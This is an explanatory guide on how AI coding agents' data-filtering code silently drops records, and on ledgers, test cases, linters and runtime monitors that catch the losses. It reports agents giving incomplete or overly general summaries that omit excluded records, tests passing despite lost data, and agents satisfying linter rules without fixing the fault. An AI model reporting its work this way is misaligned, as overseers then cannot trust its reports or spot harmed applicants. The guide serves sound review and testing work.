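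Comparing all columns often finds too few duplicates. Someone who applies on Monday and again on Tuesday has two submission dates, so the rows differ. Comparing only the email can find too many. If a charity worker submits applications for twelve clients from one email address, the filter keeps one client and drops eleven. Comparing emails can also miss real duplicates, because `Ana@example.org` and `ana@example.org` don't match as text. Only someone who knows how people apply can choose the key, meaning the field or fields that identify a record.

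### Why two blanks count as the same person

In the grant filter, the blank emails are empty strings, which are equal. If the agent had loaded the file with `read_csv`, they would have been NaN. The result would have been the same, because pandas treats missing values as equal when it removes duplicates, though not when it compares them with `==`.

h-vetinari (2018), a contributor to pandas, traced this to an internal step that replaces each distinct value with a number. In the example, a 3 gets the number 0, while NaN and None both get -1. Once pandas works with these numbers, the missing values look alike.

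A quick check before deduplication is to list the most frequent keys:

```python
df["email"].value_counts(dropna=False).head(10)
```

In the grant file, the list begins with a blank that occurs 31 times. If the blanks are NaN, `value_counts` leaves them out unless `dropna=False` is set, and every address appears to be unique.

### Deduplication without the word "duplicate"

A reviewer who searches the code for "duplicate" will miss several common forms. A Python dictionary holds one value per key, so storing records by email removes duplicates as a side effect:

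```python
by_email = {row["email"]: row for row in rows}
rows = list(by_email.values())
```

Each new row overwrites any earlier one with the same email. The 960 rows again become 930, but the dictionary keeps the last applicant with a blank email instead of the first. If the agent mistakenly wrote `row.get("Email")` for a column headed `email`, every key would be `None` and the dictionary would keep only one applicant.

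| Code | Records that count as the same | Copy that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with the email as key | Same email | Last |
| Loop that skips an email already in a set | Same email | First |
| `SELECT DISTINCT age, income` | Same age and income | One row with just those two values |
| `UNION` of two SQL queries | Same values in all selected columns | One row with those values |
| Upsert on email | Same email | Usually the last to arrive |
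| One file per record, named after the email | Same email | Last |

SQL's `DISTINCT` treats rows as duplicates if they match in every selected column. If two 42-year-olds both earn 28,500, the query in the table returns one row for them, and an average calculated from its output counts them once. Removing the email column from such a query to protect people's privacy can therefore reduce the number of records it returns. `UNION`, which stacks the results of two queries, also removes repeated rows, while `UNION ALL` keeps them.

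An upsert is a database command that inserts a record, or updates the existing one if the key is already there. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, empty emails would count as the same key, as they do in Python, so loading the 960 applications one by one would leave 930. If the blanks were NULL, all 960 would normally remain, because PostgreSQL's unique keys treat NULLs as different from each other by default.

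### The surviving copy can decide who qualifies

The grant file has no repeated address, but suppose an applicant applied twice from the same address, reporting an income of 35,000 in February and correcting it to 28,000 in March. If the file lists the oldest applications first, `keep="first"` keeps the February application, and the income test rejects the applicant. `keep="last"` keeps the March correction, and the applicant passes. Sorting the file with the newest first reverses both results.

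The order of the steps also matters. If the code tests income before it removes duplicates, only this applicant's 28,000 copy reaches the deduplication step, so they pass whichever copy `keep` is set to retain. But someone who corrected their income upwards, from 28,000 to 35,000, would also pass because of the application they had withdrawn, which would be a silent retention.

Some tools do not guarantee which copy they keep. Bodo, a library that runs pandas-style code on large datasets, returns the same set of keys as pandas when given a `subset`, but the "first" copy is whichever one it processes first, and it may process rows in any order. The row count would match pandas, but the incomes might differ, and so might the list of eligible applicants.

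Asking the officer what should happen to repeat applications settles the matter. If the latest one counts, the code can be explicit about it:

```python
df = df.sort_values("submitted", kind="stable")
blank = df["email"].isna() | (df["email"].str.strip() == "")
repeat = df.duplicated(subset="email", keep="last") & ~blank

df[repeat].to_csv("repeats.csv", index=False)
df = df[~repeat]          # 960 applicants
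```

The `stable` option leaves applications from the same day in their original order, so the code keeps the one that comes later in the file. The code no longer treats blank emails as matches, and it saves any removed rows to a file the officer can inspect. With this change alone, the grant filter would return between 450 and 480 applicants, depending on how many of the 30 meet the two conditions.

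### Grouping leaves out rows with a missing key

Code that counts or averages by category first splits the records into groups. pandas' *Group by* explains that grouping leaves out rows with a missing group key by default. In its example, one of the four rows has no key. The values in one column add up to 12 before grouping, but the totals for the two remaining groups add up to 8.

If 20 of the 450 eligible applicants had no region, and pandas held the missing values as NaN or a similar marker, the officer's counts by region would add up to 430. Passing `dropna=False` makes pandas show the missing group. The `csv` module reads a missing region as empty text, so those 20 applicants would appear in the table as a group with a blank name.

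*Pandas Groupby Warning* gives a larger example, with sales of 8 million grouped by region and customer segment. Rows without a segment account for 981,000, so the default would leave out about 12% of sales. The United States would lose 890,000, or 17% of its sales, and the Asia-Pacific region would lose nothing, so a manager comparing regions would see a smaller American lead than the real one.

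*Coding*, a guide to working with code from language models, lists grouping that drops rows with NULL keys as a common silent error in model-written SQL. It gives no counts, and standard SQL puts NULLs in their own group. Rows are more likely to be lost when an agent translates a SQL query into pandas and keeps the grouping but not the handling of NULLs.

Grouping can also remove duplicates. `df.groupby("email").first()` returns one row per address, and if the blank emails were NaN, it would drop all 31 of those applicants instead of 30. It also takes the first non-missing value in each column separately, so it can combine values from different applications. If someone's first application gives an age of 42 but no income, and their second gives an income of 28,500 but no age, the combined row passes the filter although neither application would.

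### An inner join drops whoever has no match

A join combines two tables by matching a shared key. Suppose the applications also had a postcode, and the officer asked for the local office of each of the 450 selected applicants. The agent might write `selected.merge(offices, on="postcode")`. By default, a pandas `merge` and a plain SQL `JOIN` both perform an inner join, which keeps only rows whose key occurs in both tables. If 30 applicants live in postcodes missing from the office list, the join drops them and returns 420 rows, even though the officer only asked for an extra column.

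Postcodes may fail to match because the list is out of date, or because those in one table contain a stray space or lost their leading zeros in a type conversion. A left join (`how="left"`) keeps every applicant and leaves the office blank where there is no match. *Coding* points out that a model picks the type of join and may not explain the choice. It suggests telling the model that every record must appear in the result and asking it to name the join it used.

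Even with a left join, a later line can remove the same people. If the code then selects offices with `capacity > 0`, the comparison is false for the 30 applicants who have no office. A reviewer therefore has to check the next condition that uses the columns added by the join.

When both tables contain missing keys, pandas matches those keys with each other, while an ordinary SQL join does not. Before any deduplication, a pandas join by email between the 31 applicants whose email is NaN and a list of past grants with four missing emails would produce 31 × 4 = 124 rows and attribute four strangers' grants to each applicant. An inner join in SQL would drop all 31 applicants.

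### A join can multiply rows and hide a loss

The same multiplication happens with any key that occurs more than once in both tables. In an example from pandas' *Merge, join, concatenate and compare*, a key that appears twice in the left table and three times in the right gives six rows. If the key is unique in one table, each row of that table appears once for every match in the other.

Suppose the office list has some postcodes twice, because an office moved and nobody deleted the old entry. If 30 of the 450 applicants live in those postcodes, each of them now takes up two rows:

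| Applicants | People | Rows after the inner join |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode listed once | 390 | 390 |
| Postcode listed twice | 30 | 60 |
| Postcode not listed | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 450 | 450 |

The row count matches what the officer expects, so checking only the total would not reveal a problem. If somebody pays one grant per row, 30 people receive two grants and 30 receive none. Counting distinct applicants instead of rows would give 420 and reveal the loss.

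*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for data agents, includes a case that shows how such an error can reach a company's headline figures. A system calculates advertising costs in three steps. The first step stores several versions of each account and marks the current one with `is_most_recent = true`, but account A001 has two rows with this mark. The second step selects the marked rows, which appears to guarantee one row per account, and joins them to the spending figures.

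| Figure | Correct | With the repeated row |
|---|---|---|
| Spending of account A001 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Company total | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| Average per account | 12,500 | 17,500 |

The wrong average is the wrong total divided by two, so the final step still counted two accounts. The extra row had already been added to A001's sum, so checking the number of accounts would not have revealed it.

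Lei and colleagues planted repeated "current" rows in their synthetic data, so the case does not show how common such rows are in company databases. The benchmark results suggest that errors often come from an earlier step. When GPT-5 built such systems from scratch, wrong calculations inherited from earlier steps were three times as common as those introduced in the current step. When it modified existing systems, as in the advertising case, the two were about equally common. GPT-5 is well behind current models, but a better model would still inherit the repeated row if it edited only the final step.

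The repeated entry has to be removed from the office list before the join. Adding `DISTINCT` or `drop_duplicates()` after the join doesn't help the 30 applicants with two rows, because their rows name different offices. Removing duplicates by email would drop the extra rows, but it might keep the office that closed, and it would again count applicants with blank emails as one person.

### Declare the join and list what did not match

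Each applicant should have one office, while an office can serve many applicants. The code can state this relationship and stop if the data violate it:

```python
merged = selected.merge(
    offices, on="postcode", how="left",
    validate="many_to_one", indicator=True,
)
unmatched = merged[merged["_merge"] == "left_only"]    # 30 applicants
```

With `validate="many_to_one"`, pandas raises an error if any postcode occurs twice in the office list. If no two applicants could share a postcode either, the right value would be `one_to_one`. For a join from offices to applicants, it would be `one_to_many`. Pandas checks nothing by default or with `many_to_many`, so a reviewer should read the value as well as look for the option. *Validating a merge*, a teaching page, recommends using `validate` on every merge.

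After the outdated offices are removed, the join returns 450 rows, one for each applicant. The `indicator` option adds a column that shows where each key occurred, and the last line uses it to list the 30 applicants without an office. This works because the join is a left join. The default inner join would drop those 30 applicants and label every remaining row "both".

Neither option catches missing values that match each other. If the office list had a single row with a missing postcode, that key would be unique, and pandas would assign that office to every applicant whose postcode is also missing. Removing office rows without a postcode first, with `offices.dropna(subset=["postcode"])`, prevents this and sends those applicants to the unmatched list.

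SQL has no equivalent of `validate` in an ordinary join, so the agent has to run two queries of its own:

```sql
SELECT postcode, COUNT(*) FROM offices
GROUP BY postcode HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;

SELECT s.* FROM selected s
LEFT JOIN offices o ON s.postcode = o.postcode
WHERE o.postcode IS NULL;
```

The first query lists postcodes that would duplicate rows, and the second lists applicants that an inner join would drop. If both return no rows, the join neither drops nor duplicates any applicants.

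## Count the records and test the filter with known cases

If every applicant in the file must appear in the count with an outcome and a reason, a reviewer can detect a lost record whichever line of code dropped it. The reviewer can also read the code to look for the five idioms, but that is slow in a large program and works only if the reviewer recognizes each one.

### Build the exclusion ledger

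An *exclusion ledger* is a table that gives every input record one outcome and one reason, so that the numbers add up:

input = kept + excluded for the first reason + excluded for the second reason + …

Each record needs an identifier. The grant file has no application numbers, and the email address won't do because 31 applicants left it blank. The simplest solution is to number the rows while reading the file, before any line that can drop one:

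```python
with open("applications.csv", newline="") as f:
    raw = [{"id": n, **row} for n, row in enumerate(csv.DictReader(f), 1)]
source = pd.DataFrame(raw).set_index("id")    # the original text
```

The agent's loop then goes through `raw` instead of the file and otherwise stays the same. The code also saves the table at three points: `parsed` after the loop, `unique` after deduplication and `result` at the end. The ledger compares these tables with the original text:

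```python
age = pd.to_numeric(source["age"], errors="coerce")
income = pd.to_numeric(source["income"], errors="coerce")

ledger = pd.Series("unexplained", index=source.index)
ledger[age.isna()] = "age blank"
ledger[income.isna()] = "income unreadable"
ledger[(age < 18) | (income >= 30000)] = "fails the stated rule"
ledger[~source.index.isin(unique["id"])] = "email matched another"
ledger[~source.index.isin(parsed["id"])] = "date unreadable"
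ledger[source.index.isin(result["id"])] = "kept"
ledger.value_counts()
```

Each line overwrites the reasons set by the lines above it, so a record that fails at several steps gets the reason for the first step it failed. An applicant who is 15 and left the income blank is recorded under the stated rule, because their age alone is enough to exclude them.

| Outcome | Reason | Records |
|---|---|---|
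| Kept | Meets both conditions | 450 |
| Excluded | Under 18, or income of 30,000 or more | 335 |
| Excluded | Date unreadable | 40 |
| Excluded | Blank email matched another blank email | 30 |
| Excluded | Income unreadable | 120 |
| Excluded | Age blank | 25 |
| Excluded | Unexplained | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 |

The label "unexplained" keeps a loss that nobody had thought of from being counted as a proper exclusion. It would be shorter to start with "fails the stated rule" and let that label cover whatever is left over, but this would hide such a loss, because the sum would still be 1,000.

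*Coding* suggests a check with a similar weakness. The check stops the program unless the rows before cleaning equal the rows after cleaning plus `rows_dropped`. If the script calculates `rows_dropped` by subtracting one count from the other, the check always passes.

The same page suggests two more checks. One requires that no column has more missing values after cleaning than before. The final 450 applicants pass this check because the last line of the filter has already removed every NaN. The check catches the new missing values only if it runs straight after the conversion. The other check requires the set of categories to stay the same. If the file had a column for the regional office, this check would detect a small office that lost all its applications.

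If an agent also writes the ledger, it may give a group the wrong reason. `source.groupby(ledger).sample(5)` prints five original rows for each reason, which a person can read in a minute. Of the 120 applicants with an unreadable income, 70 typed a comma, so five sampled rows have only about a 1% chance of all being blank.

### What a plain count misses

Printing the number of rows after every step is better than printing it only at the start and the end, as many scripts do. For the grant filter, the start and end counts are 1,000 and 450, which the agent's summary already contains. Counting after every step gives 1,000, 960, 930, 930 and 450, so the losses are 40, 30, 0 and 480. The officer could ask about the 40 and the 30. But the 480 includes the other 145 silent exclusions along with the 335 people who really fail the rule, and a loss of that size looks normal in the step that applies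 the rule.

Totals can also match by accident, as they did in the join with the office list, but identifiers show which applicants are repeated or missing. Identifiers also help when an agent rewrites a filter, because the old and new versions may both return 450 applicants but not the same ones. The expression `set(old["id"]) ^ set(new["id"])` gives the IDs that only one version kept.

### Compare the input with an outside total

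The ledger starts with the rows the program received, so finding out whether any records never arrived requires a total from somewhere else. For a file, *Coding* recommends counting the lines in the shell with `wc -l` and subtracting one for the header. This count is too high if a field contains a line break. A total from the system that produced the file is better, such as the number of submissions shown on the grant programme's website.

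*Claude Code isn’t going to replace data engineers (yet)* (Moffatt, 2026) describes a large loss of this kind. Moffatt asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to build a set of tables from the UK Environment Agency's flood-monitoring service using dbt, a tool that builds tables from SQL files and tests them. He told the agent to fix errors and re-run the build until it passed. The build finished and its tests passed, but the agent's script had fetched only 1,493 of about 5,458 measuring stations (27%).

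The script asked the service for at most 2,000 stations. According to Claude's later explanation, the service also silently limits its answers to 2,000. Neither limit explains why only 1,493 arrived, and Claude guessed that they were the first page.

The tests could not detect the missing stations because they checked only the stations in the table. For example, they checked that every station had an identifier and that no identifier occurred twice, which is true whether the table has 1,493 stations or 5,458. Tests of this sort do find faults in the rows that are present. In another session, they failed because 631 stations had no coordinates. Claude queried the service, confirmed that the coordinates were missing from the source, and turned the failures into warnings.

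Moffatt points out that the gap becomes evident only when somebody asks why so many water-level readings belong to no known station. Listing the readings that have no known station would therefore have revealed the loss, even without an outside total to compare against.

Moffatt's companion post, *Evaluating Claude's dbt Skills* (2026), says that a script first checked the agent's projects for things like certain folders, and then language models graded each project on nine criteria. Moffatt notes that such a script finds only what someone has coded it to find. He would now add a penalty for errors such as one run's loss of about 60% of the station data. Comparing the row count with 5,458 takes one line of code.

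### Run ten records with known outcomes

The ledger covers only one file and doesn't show how the filter handles faults absent from that month's data, so the second step is to run the filter on a few made-up records. In the table below, every applicant is 42, earns 20000, applied on `2026-03-14` and has a unique email address, except where the second column gives something else.

| Case | What is different | Idiom it tests | Right outcome | Agent's filter |
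|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age 18, income `29999` | None, just inside both limits | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | Age 17 | None, just outside | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3 | Income `30000` | None, just outside | Dropped | Dropped |
| 4 | Date `14/03/2026` | Error handling | Kept | Dropped |
| 5 | Income blank | Comparison with a missing value | Set aside | Dropped |
| 6 | Income `28,500` | Type conversion | Kept | Dropped |
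| 7 | Age blank | Default | Set aside | Dropped |
| 8 | Email blank | Deduplication | Kept | Kept |
| 9 | Email blank | Deduplication | Kept | Dropped |
| 10 | Income `0` | Default | Kept | Kept |

The agent's filter gets five of the ten wrong, one for each idiom. Somebody who knows the grant programme should fill in the "right outcome" column before anyone runs the code. The officer has to decide what should happen to a blank income, which the original request left open. If the agent fills in the column, it may repeat the misunderstanding already in the filter.

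If the agent puts its code into a function, here called `select`, the comparison takes a few lines:

```python
should_keep = {1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10}
got = set(select("cases.csv")["id"].astype(int))
should_keep - got      # {4, 6, 9}, wrongly dropped
got - should_keep      # empty, nobody wrongly kept
```

Cases 5 and 7 are missing from both answers, so a filter that drops them entirely passes this comparison. They belong on a list of people to contact, and a separate check needs to confirm that they are on it.

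The choice of cases matters more than their number. An income of `41,000` would be a poor test of type conversion, since the filter drops that applicant because of the comma, but the applicant should be dropped anyway. The odd date should come early in the file, because in the last row it would give the same result whether the error handler was around the whole loop or inside it. The ten records should also run together, because some faults appear only when certain records are in the same run. For example, deduplication removes a record with a blank email only if another record also has one. Likewise, if an error handler surrounds the age condition, the blank age in case 7 can disable that condition for every record, which shows up when case 2 stays in the result.

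*Coding* warns that made-up data is useless as a test if it is too clean. Ten applicants with standard dates and plain whole numbers would all pass here. *Coding* also advises breaking something on purpose to see whether the check fails. For example, changing 18 to 16 in a copy of the filter should make case 2 fail.

Testing with known cases catches only the faults that somebody thought of. A review of 15 past incidents in the personal-assistant system that Wu runs found that the system's automatic checks had prevented none of them. After the repairs, the checks blocked the same faults 87% of the times they recurred. So whenever the ledger shows a new kind of loss, it is worth adding one such record to the known cases.

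### Tests that need no known answer

The reviewer can run some tests on the real file even though nobody knows the right outcome for each of its 1,000 applicants. The reviewer changes something that shouldn't affect the result and checks that the filter still selects the same people. Programmers call this metamorphic testing.

Number formats are a good place to start. An income of "28500" and one of "28,500" are the same, so rewriting one as the other must not change anybody's outcome:

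```python
def add_commas(text):
    return f"{int(text):,}" if text.isdigit() else text

changed = source.assign(income=source["income"].map(add_commas))
```

Given this version of the file, the grant filter would keep only applicants with incomes below 1,000, because larger incomes contain a comma. Rewriting the dates with the day first would make it drop every applicant.

The order of the rows shouldn't matter either. After a shuffle, the filter can keep a different one of the 31 applicants with a blank email, which changes the list of identifiers even if its length stays the same. Shuffling also exposes handlers that copy the previous applicant's age or end the loop at the first bad date. Another test is to split the file in two, filter each half and join the results. If both halves contain blank emails, deduplication leaves 931 rows instead of 930. Real repeat applications can also cause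 a difference, so the reviewer has to look at the records involved.

A rule and its opposite must together return every record exactly once. The opposite of "18 or over and below 30,000" is "under 18, or 30,000 or more":

```python
eligible = df[(df["age"] >= 18) & (df["income"] < 30000)]    # 450
opposite = df[(df["age"] < 18) | (df["income"] >= 30000)]    # 360
```

The two lists contain 810 applicants, so 190 of the original 1,000 are on neither. These are the 40 with odd dates, the 30 with blank emails and the 120 with unreadable incomes. The 25 with blank ages aren't among them, because their default age of 0 puts them on the second list. If the agent instead writes the opposite condition with `~`, the 120 with unreadable incomes move to the second list too, and only 70 applicants are on neither.

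| Check | 40 odd dates | 30 blank emails | 120 unreadable incomes | 25 blank ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count at the start and end | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Count after every step | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Rule and opposite, using `~` | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Rule and opposite, written out | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Ten known cases | Found | Found | Found | Found |
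| Exclusion ledger | Found | Found | Found | Found |

The blank ages are the hardest to find because a default value replaces them. You can find them with the ledger, which goes back to the original text, or with the known cases, for which a person has already decided the correct result. You still need the ledger because the known cases don't show how many applicants each fault affects.

### What static checks can see

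A linter is a program that reads code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. Ruff, a popular linter for Python, has two rules that fit the handler in the grant filter. Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* flags code that catches every exception, and Astral's *try-except-continue (S112)* flags handlers that skip to the next item. The second rule comes from Bandit, a tool that looks for security problems, and OpenStack's *B112* illustrates it with almost the same loop. Bandit flags these handlers because an unusual number of errors may mean that someone is attacking the service, and the handler would hide those errors.

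The better-known rule E722, which OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, lists for both Ruff and flake8, would not help. It flags only a bare `except:` that names no exception class at all. Ruff's older default set included E722 but neither of the other two rules. According to Astral, version 0.16 turns on 413 rules by default instead of 59. Naming the rules on the command line makes the result independent of the version:

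```bash
ruff check --select BLE001,S112 filter.py
grep -nE "coerce|fillna|dropna|drop_duplicates|merge|groupby| or 0" filter.py
```

The second command is a plain text search for the other idioms. In the grant filter, it finds the default for blank ages, the deduplication and the conversion.

An agent can satisfy these linter rules without keeping any more records. If it replaces `except Exception` with `except ValueError`, neither rule is triggered under its default settings, and the loop still drops the same 40 applicants. Logging the exception also satisfies the first rule. Since version 0.16, more of Python's logging methods count, so even a message at a level that Python doesn't normally display can satisfy the rule.

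Neither command can find library defaults, such as treating a comparison with NaN as false or blank emails as matches, because the code doesn't state them. In this file, the linter rules flag one line, which accounts for 40 of the 215 silent exclusions.

### What ordinary tests leave out

Agents often deliver tests with their code, and a reviewer may take a passing test run as evidence that the filter works. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* looked at 4,882 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to public projects. Half of those that changed the program itself did not change its tests.

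The researchers then ran the tests of the projects they could build, covering 1,664 sets of changes in Python and 213 in Java. They recorded which of the agents' new lines the tests ran.

| Type of new line | Python, never run | Java, never run |
|---|---|---|
| Inside error handling | 81.0% of 1,356 | 86.0% of 43 |
| `continue` | 90.2% of 204 | 0% of 2 |
| Assignment | 63.1% of 9,472 | 16.1% of 671 |
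| `if` | 62.5% of 3,094 | 13.3% of 308 |

The Java figure for error handling stands out from the other Java rows, but it comes from only 43 lines, and the Java projects were smaller than usual. In Python, the tests missed most lines of every kind, and error handling had the worst coverage. The figure for `continue` is the most relevant here because that statement removes the 40 applicants in the grant loop.

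New tests don't necessarily run the new code. Of the 605 Python changes that included tests, 469 gained no coverage from them, and in about three quarters of those the agent had written new tests that ran other parts of the program. A line may also be wrong even if a test runs it. A test with one odd date would run `continue` and pass unless it also checked that the applicant was still in the output.

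The same kind of measurement can show whether the ten known cases are adequate. A coverage tool such as pytest-cov lists the lines that no test reached. If the `continue` line is among them, none of the cases contains a date that the filter fails to read.

### Automatic checks while the agent works

Some newer systems check an agent's data operations as they happen. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes ADP-MA, an IBM system in which several agents plan, write and run data-processing code. A separate monitor applies fixed rules after each step, without using a language model.

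In one task, the system had to average a measure of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly readings. The files had no header row, so pandas used the first reading as the column names. The join that followed multiplied the number of rows by 260 without raising an error. The monitor detected this in a trial run on 100 rows, because it warns when a table grows more than fivefold. The system planned the join again with the right column names, and the next attempt passed.

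The limits suit disasters of that size. The grant filter's losses are much smaller:

| Step in the grant filter | Change | Monitor warns at | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading loop | 4% of rows lost | 30% | No |
| Deduplication | 3% of rows lost | 30% | No |
| Conversion of incomes | Missing values up by 13 percentage points | 20 points | No |
| Final conditions | 52% of rows lost | 30% | Yes |

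The only warning is about the step that is supposed to drop applicants. It would appear even if every age and income were readable and the step removed only the 335 applicants who fail the rule, because they are 36% of the 930. Khurana set the limits using 30 trial tasks, and lower limits would raise more false alarms.

ADP-MA's contracts for each step would do better, because they can require the number of rows to stay the same. The reading loop would then fail if it lost even one applicant. But a language model also writes the contracts, so it has to specify that reading dates shouldn't remove any applicants.

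The system tries new code on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, then the whole file. Small trials save money but can miss rare faults. A random sample of 10 grant applications has about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 40 unusual dates, and about a 4% chance of including at least two blank emails. With 100 rows, the chances rise to 98% and 82%.

Some faults change neither the number of rows nor the number of missing values. In a set of 105 scientific tasks, Khurana traced 18 failures to placeholder numbers such as 9999.99 that had gone into calculations as real values. The fix was a cleaning step in the template for all generated code.

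Asking a language model to criticize the work is not a reliable substitute for testing it with known cases. On 100 simple database questions, ADP-MA answered 68% correctly without its critic and 61% with it. The critic raised unlikely cases, such as a filter that returns nothing, and the agent responded with defensive changes that introduced new errors. Khurana expects the critic to be more useful in complicated tasks. Even so, a reviewer should run the known cases again after asking an agent to "make the filter more robust".

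Yan and colleagues' RADAR runtime, which is unrelated to the RADAR benchmark of imperfect tables, checks operations in more detail. The agent must submit each operation in a fixed form that names its inputs. The runtime records what the agent has seen of the data and compares each new operation with that record. For example, if a complete list of a column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the runtime rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the two real values. It also rejects joining two five-row rankings without a matching condition, because the result would have 25 rows.

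Yan and colleagues first examined an existing agent, DS-STAR, which repeatedly checks its own plans and results. On 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, 580 of its runs scored zero, and 405 of those returned a wrong result that looked normal. They then ran the same tasks with the RADAR runtime.

| | DS-STAR | RADAR runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Runs that delivered no result | 84 | 24 |
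| Silent errors, share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Transformation errors, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Scope or selection errors, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Both systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The audit covers only runs that scored zero, so it leaves out partly correct results. The checks account for only part of the improvement. The RADAR runtime also searches the files before the analysis starts and shows the agent the relevant parts. Silent errors rose from 289 to 409 without that search and to 377 without the checks, so showing the agent more of the data at the start apparently helped at least as much as catching its mistakes later.

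### Why selection errors get through

Transformation errors fell by more than two thirds, while errors in scope or selection (the choice of which data to use) hardly changed, going from about 171 results to about 161. Selection errors made up 42% of the silent errors with DS-STAR and 56% with the RADAR runtime.

A transformation error often leaves a contradiction in the data, such as 25 rows from two lists of five, which the runtime can detect without any information about what the user wanted. A selection error usually leaves no such contradiction. In the grant filter, the income column exists and contains numbers, the comparison is valid, and all 450 applicants in the result meet both conditions. The result conflicts only with what the officer meant, and the agent, not the runtime, interprets the request.

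Each check is also deliberately limited to the forms of SQL it supports and to cases where the runtime has complete information. If the agent has seen only part of a column, the runtime can't determine whether a value is absent, so it lets the filter through. The pre-query checks read SQL, so they would not examine a Python loop like the one that drops the 40 unusual dates.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* gives examples in which the data contain no contradiction. An agent might count all of a company's transactions for a report that should cover only one jurisdiction, or choose patients by the date of a visit instead of the date of diagnosis. Both queries run without errors, and a ledger for either would add up, since every exclusion follows the condition in the code.

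A known case can catch these errors because the user has already decided whether the filter should keep it. If a medical study should include everyone diagnosed in March, one made-up patient diagnosed in March with a visit in April is enough to show whether the filter uses the diagnosis date or the visit date.

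## Compare the agent's summary with the code: what is left out and why

The grants officer sees only the agent's report, "Filtered to adults with income below 30,000; 450 of 1,000 remain", and not the ledger or the test cases. To compare this summary with the code, a reviewer can list every step that could remove a record or change a value that a later condition uses, then look for each step in the summary.

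The grant filter has five such steps. The agent's report describes only the last, which applies the two final conditions, and doesn't mention that a missing income counts as a failure.

### What researchers have counted so far

No published study appears to count how often agents' summaries mention skipped rows, missing values, failed conversions, defaults or deduplication. The claim that summaries almost never mention them is therefore an inference from studies of related questions.

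Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work its final report covers. In 5,115 sessions, the average report covered 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. Coverage was only 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code.

However, that study counts each use of a tool, such as editing a file, as one action. Writing the whole grant filter could be a single action, and the agent's one-line report would count as covering it. The study therefore shows how much agents compress their work, but not which parts of a script they leave out.

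In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents matched the code. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before accepting it. The descriptions of 406 pull requests (1.7%) matched the code badly.

The score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines three signals:

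score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task wording

The first signal compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The second checks whether the change includes the file types the description mentions, such as tests. The third checks whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counts as a bad mismatch.

None of these signals can detect a single line that skips records. Adding `except Exception: continue` to the grant filter hardly changes the amount of code and doesn't change the file types or the kind of task. Even a description far too short for its code would pass if the other two signals had perfect scores, because they alone give 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss subtle mismatches. In their test on human-labelled pull requests, it found only 55% of the clear mismatches.

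They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes that the code did not contain. Descriptions that left out significant changes made up 22.0% overall and 52.8% for the agent Cursor. Many of the 432 were sampled for their low scores, so 22% is not the rate for pull requests in general. Still, the exercise shows that people find omissions when they read the code next to the description.

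Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports against the agents' own records, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They did not check for omissions, so the grant report would count as faithful.

Some of their cases do involve code that loses or keeps the wrong items. In one, an agent added a database setup routine and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. But the routine discarded every SQL statement because each block of statements began with a comment. In another, an agent reported that a list now left out certain work sessions. But under one condition, the function returned early without the identifiers it needed, so the filter removed nothing. The tests passed in that case too. Unlike the grant report, both of these reports contained a sentence that the records could disprove.

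### Wrong summaries and summaries that are too general

A more direct test is to change the code and see whether the summary changes with it. Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made three altered copies of each of 50 Python programs written by people. They asked a model to explain each original and its copies in plain English. A person compared the explanations, and the model passed if they revealed the planted change.

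| Planted change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement removed, repeated or moved | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| A comparison or arithmetic operator changed | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| A constant or parameter changed | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All 150 changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2 did far better than GPT-4, and today's models are newer than both. But GPT-5.2 did worst on changes to whole statements, the type of change most similar to a line that skips a record. Most of the programs were single functions. On a separate set of more varied programs, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for programs that ran several tasks at once. Khatib and colleagues did not repeat that test with GPT-5.2.

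Some model-written summaries were wrong. One function returned the smallest item in a collection, and an altered copy returned the last item. GPT-4 still wrote that the copy returned the smallest.

Other summaries were true but too general to show the change. In one altered function, a search no longer returned the item it found. GPT-4 described the search in both versions but didn't mention what either returned. Khatib and colleagues count both kinds of summary as failures and don't give separate totals.

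The grant report belongs to the second kind. A reviewer can check for this by asking whether the same sentence would still be true if the filter were repaired. If the code accepted commas, other date formats and blank emails, the agent could still report "Filtered to adults with income below 30,000" and change only the record count. A reader therefore can't tell from that sentence how the code handles any of these cases.

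Data agents also produce summaries of the first kind. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions. In one condition, the model wrote a short summary of the operations it intended, then the SQL query. Of the 83 queries that ran, 16 failed a check that the answer agreed with both the query and the summary. The check uses fixed rules and can reject a query just because it is written differently, so the true number of mismatches may be lower.

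In another condition, the model first filled in a structured form listing the tables, filters, joins and calculations that the query should use. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* calls this form an execution contract. All 82 queries that ran passed the same check, but only 40 of the 100 passed a stricter comparison with the correct query. A description can therefore agree with the code while both differ from what the user asked for.

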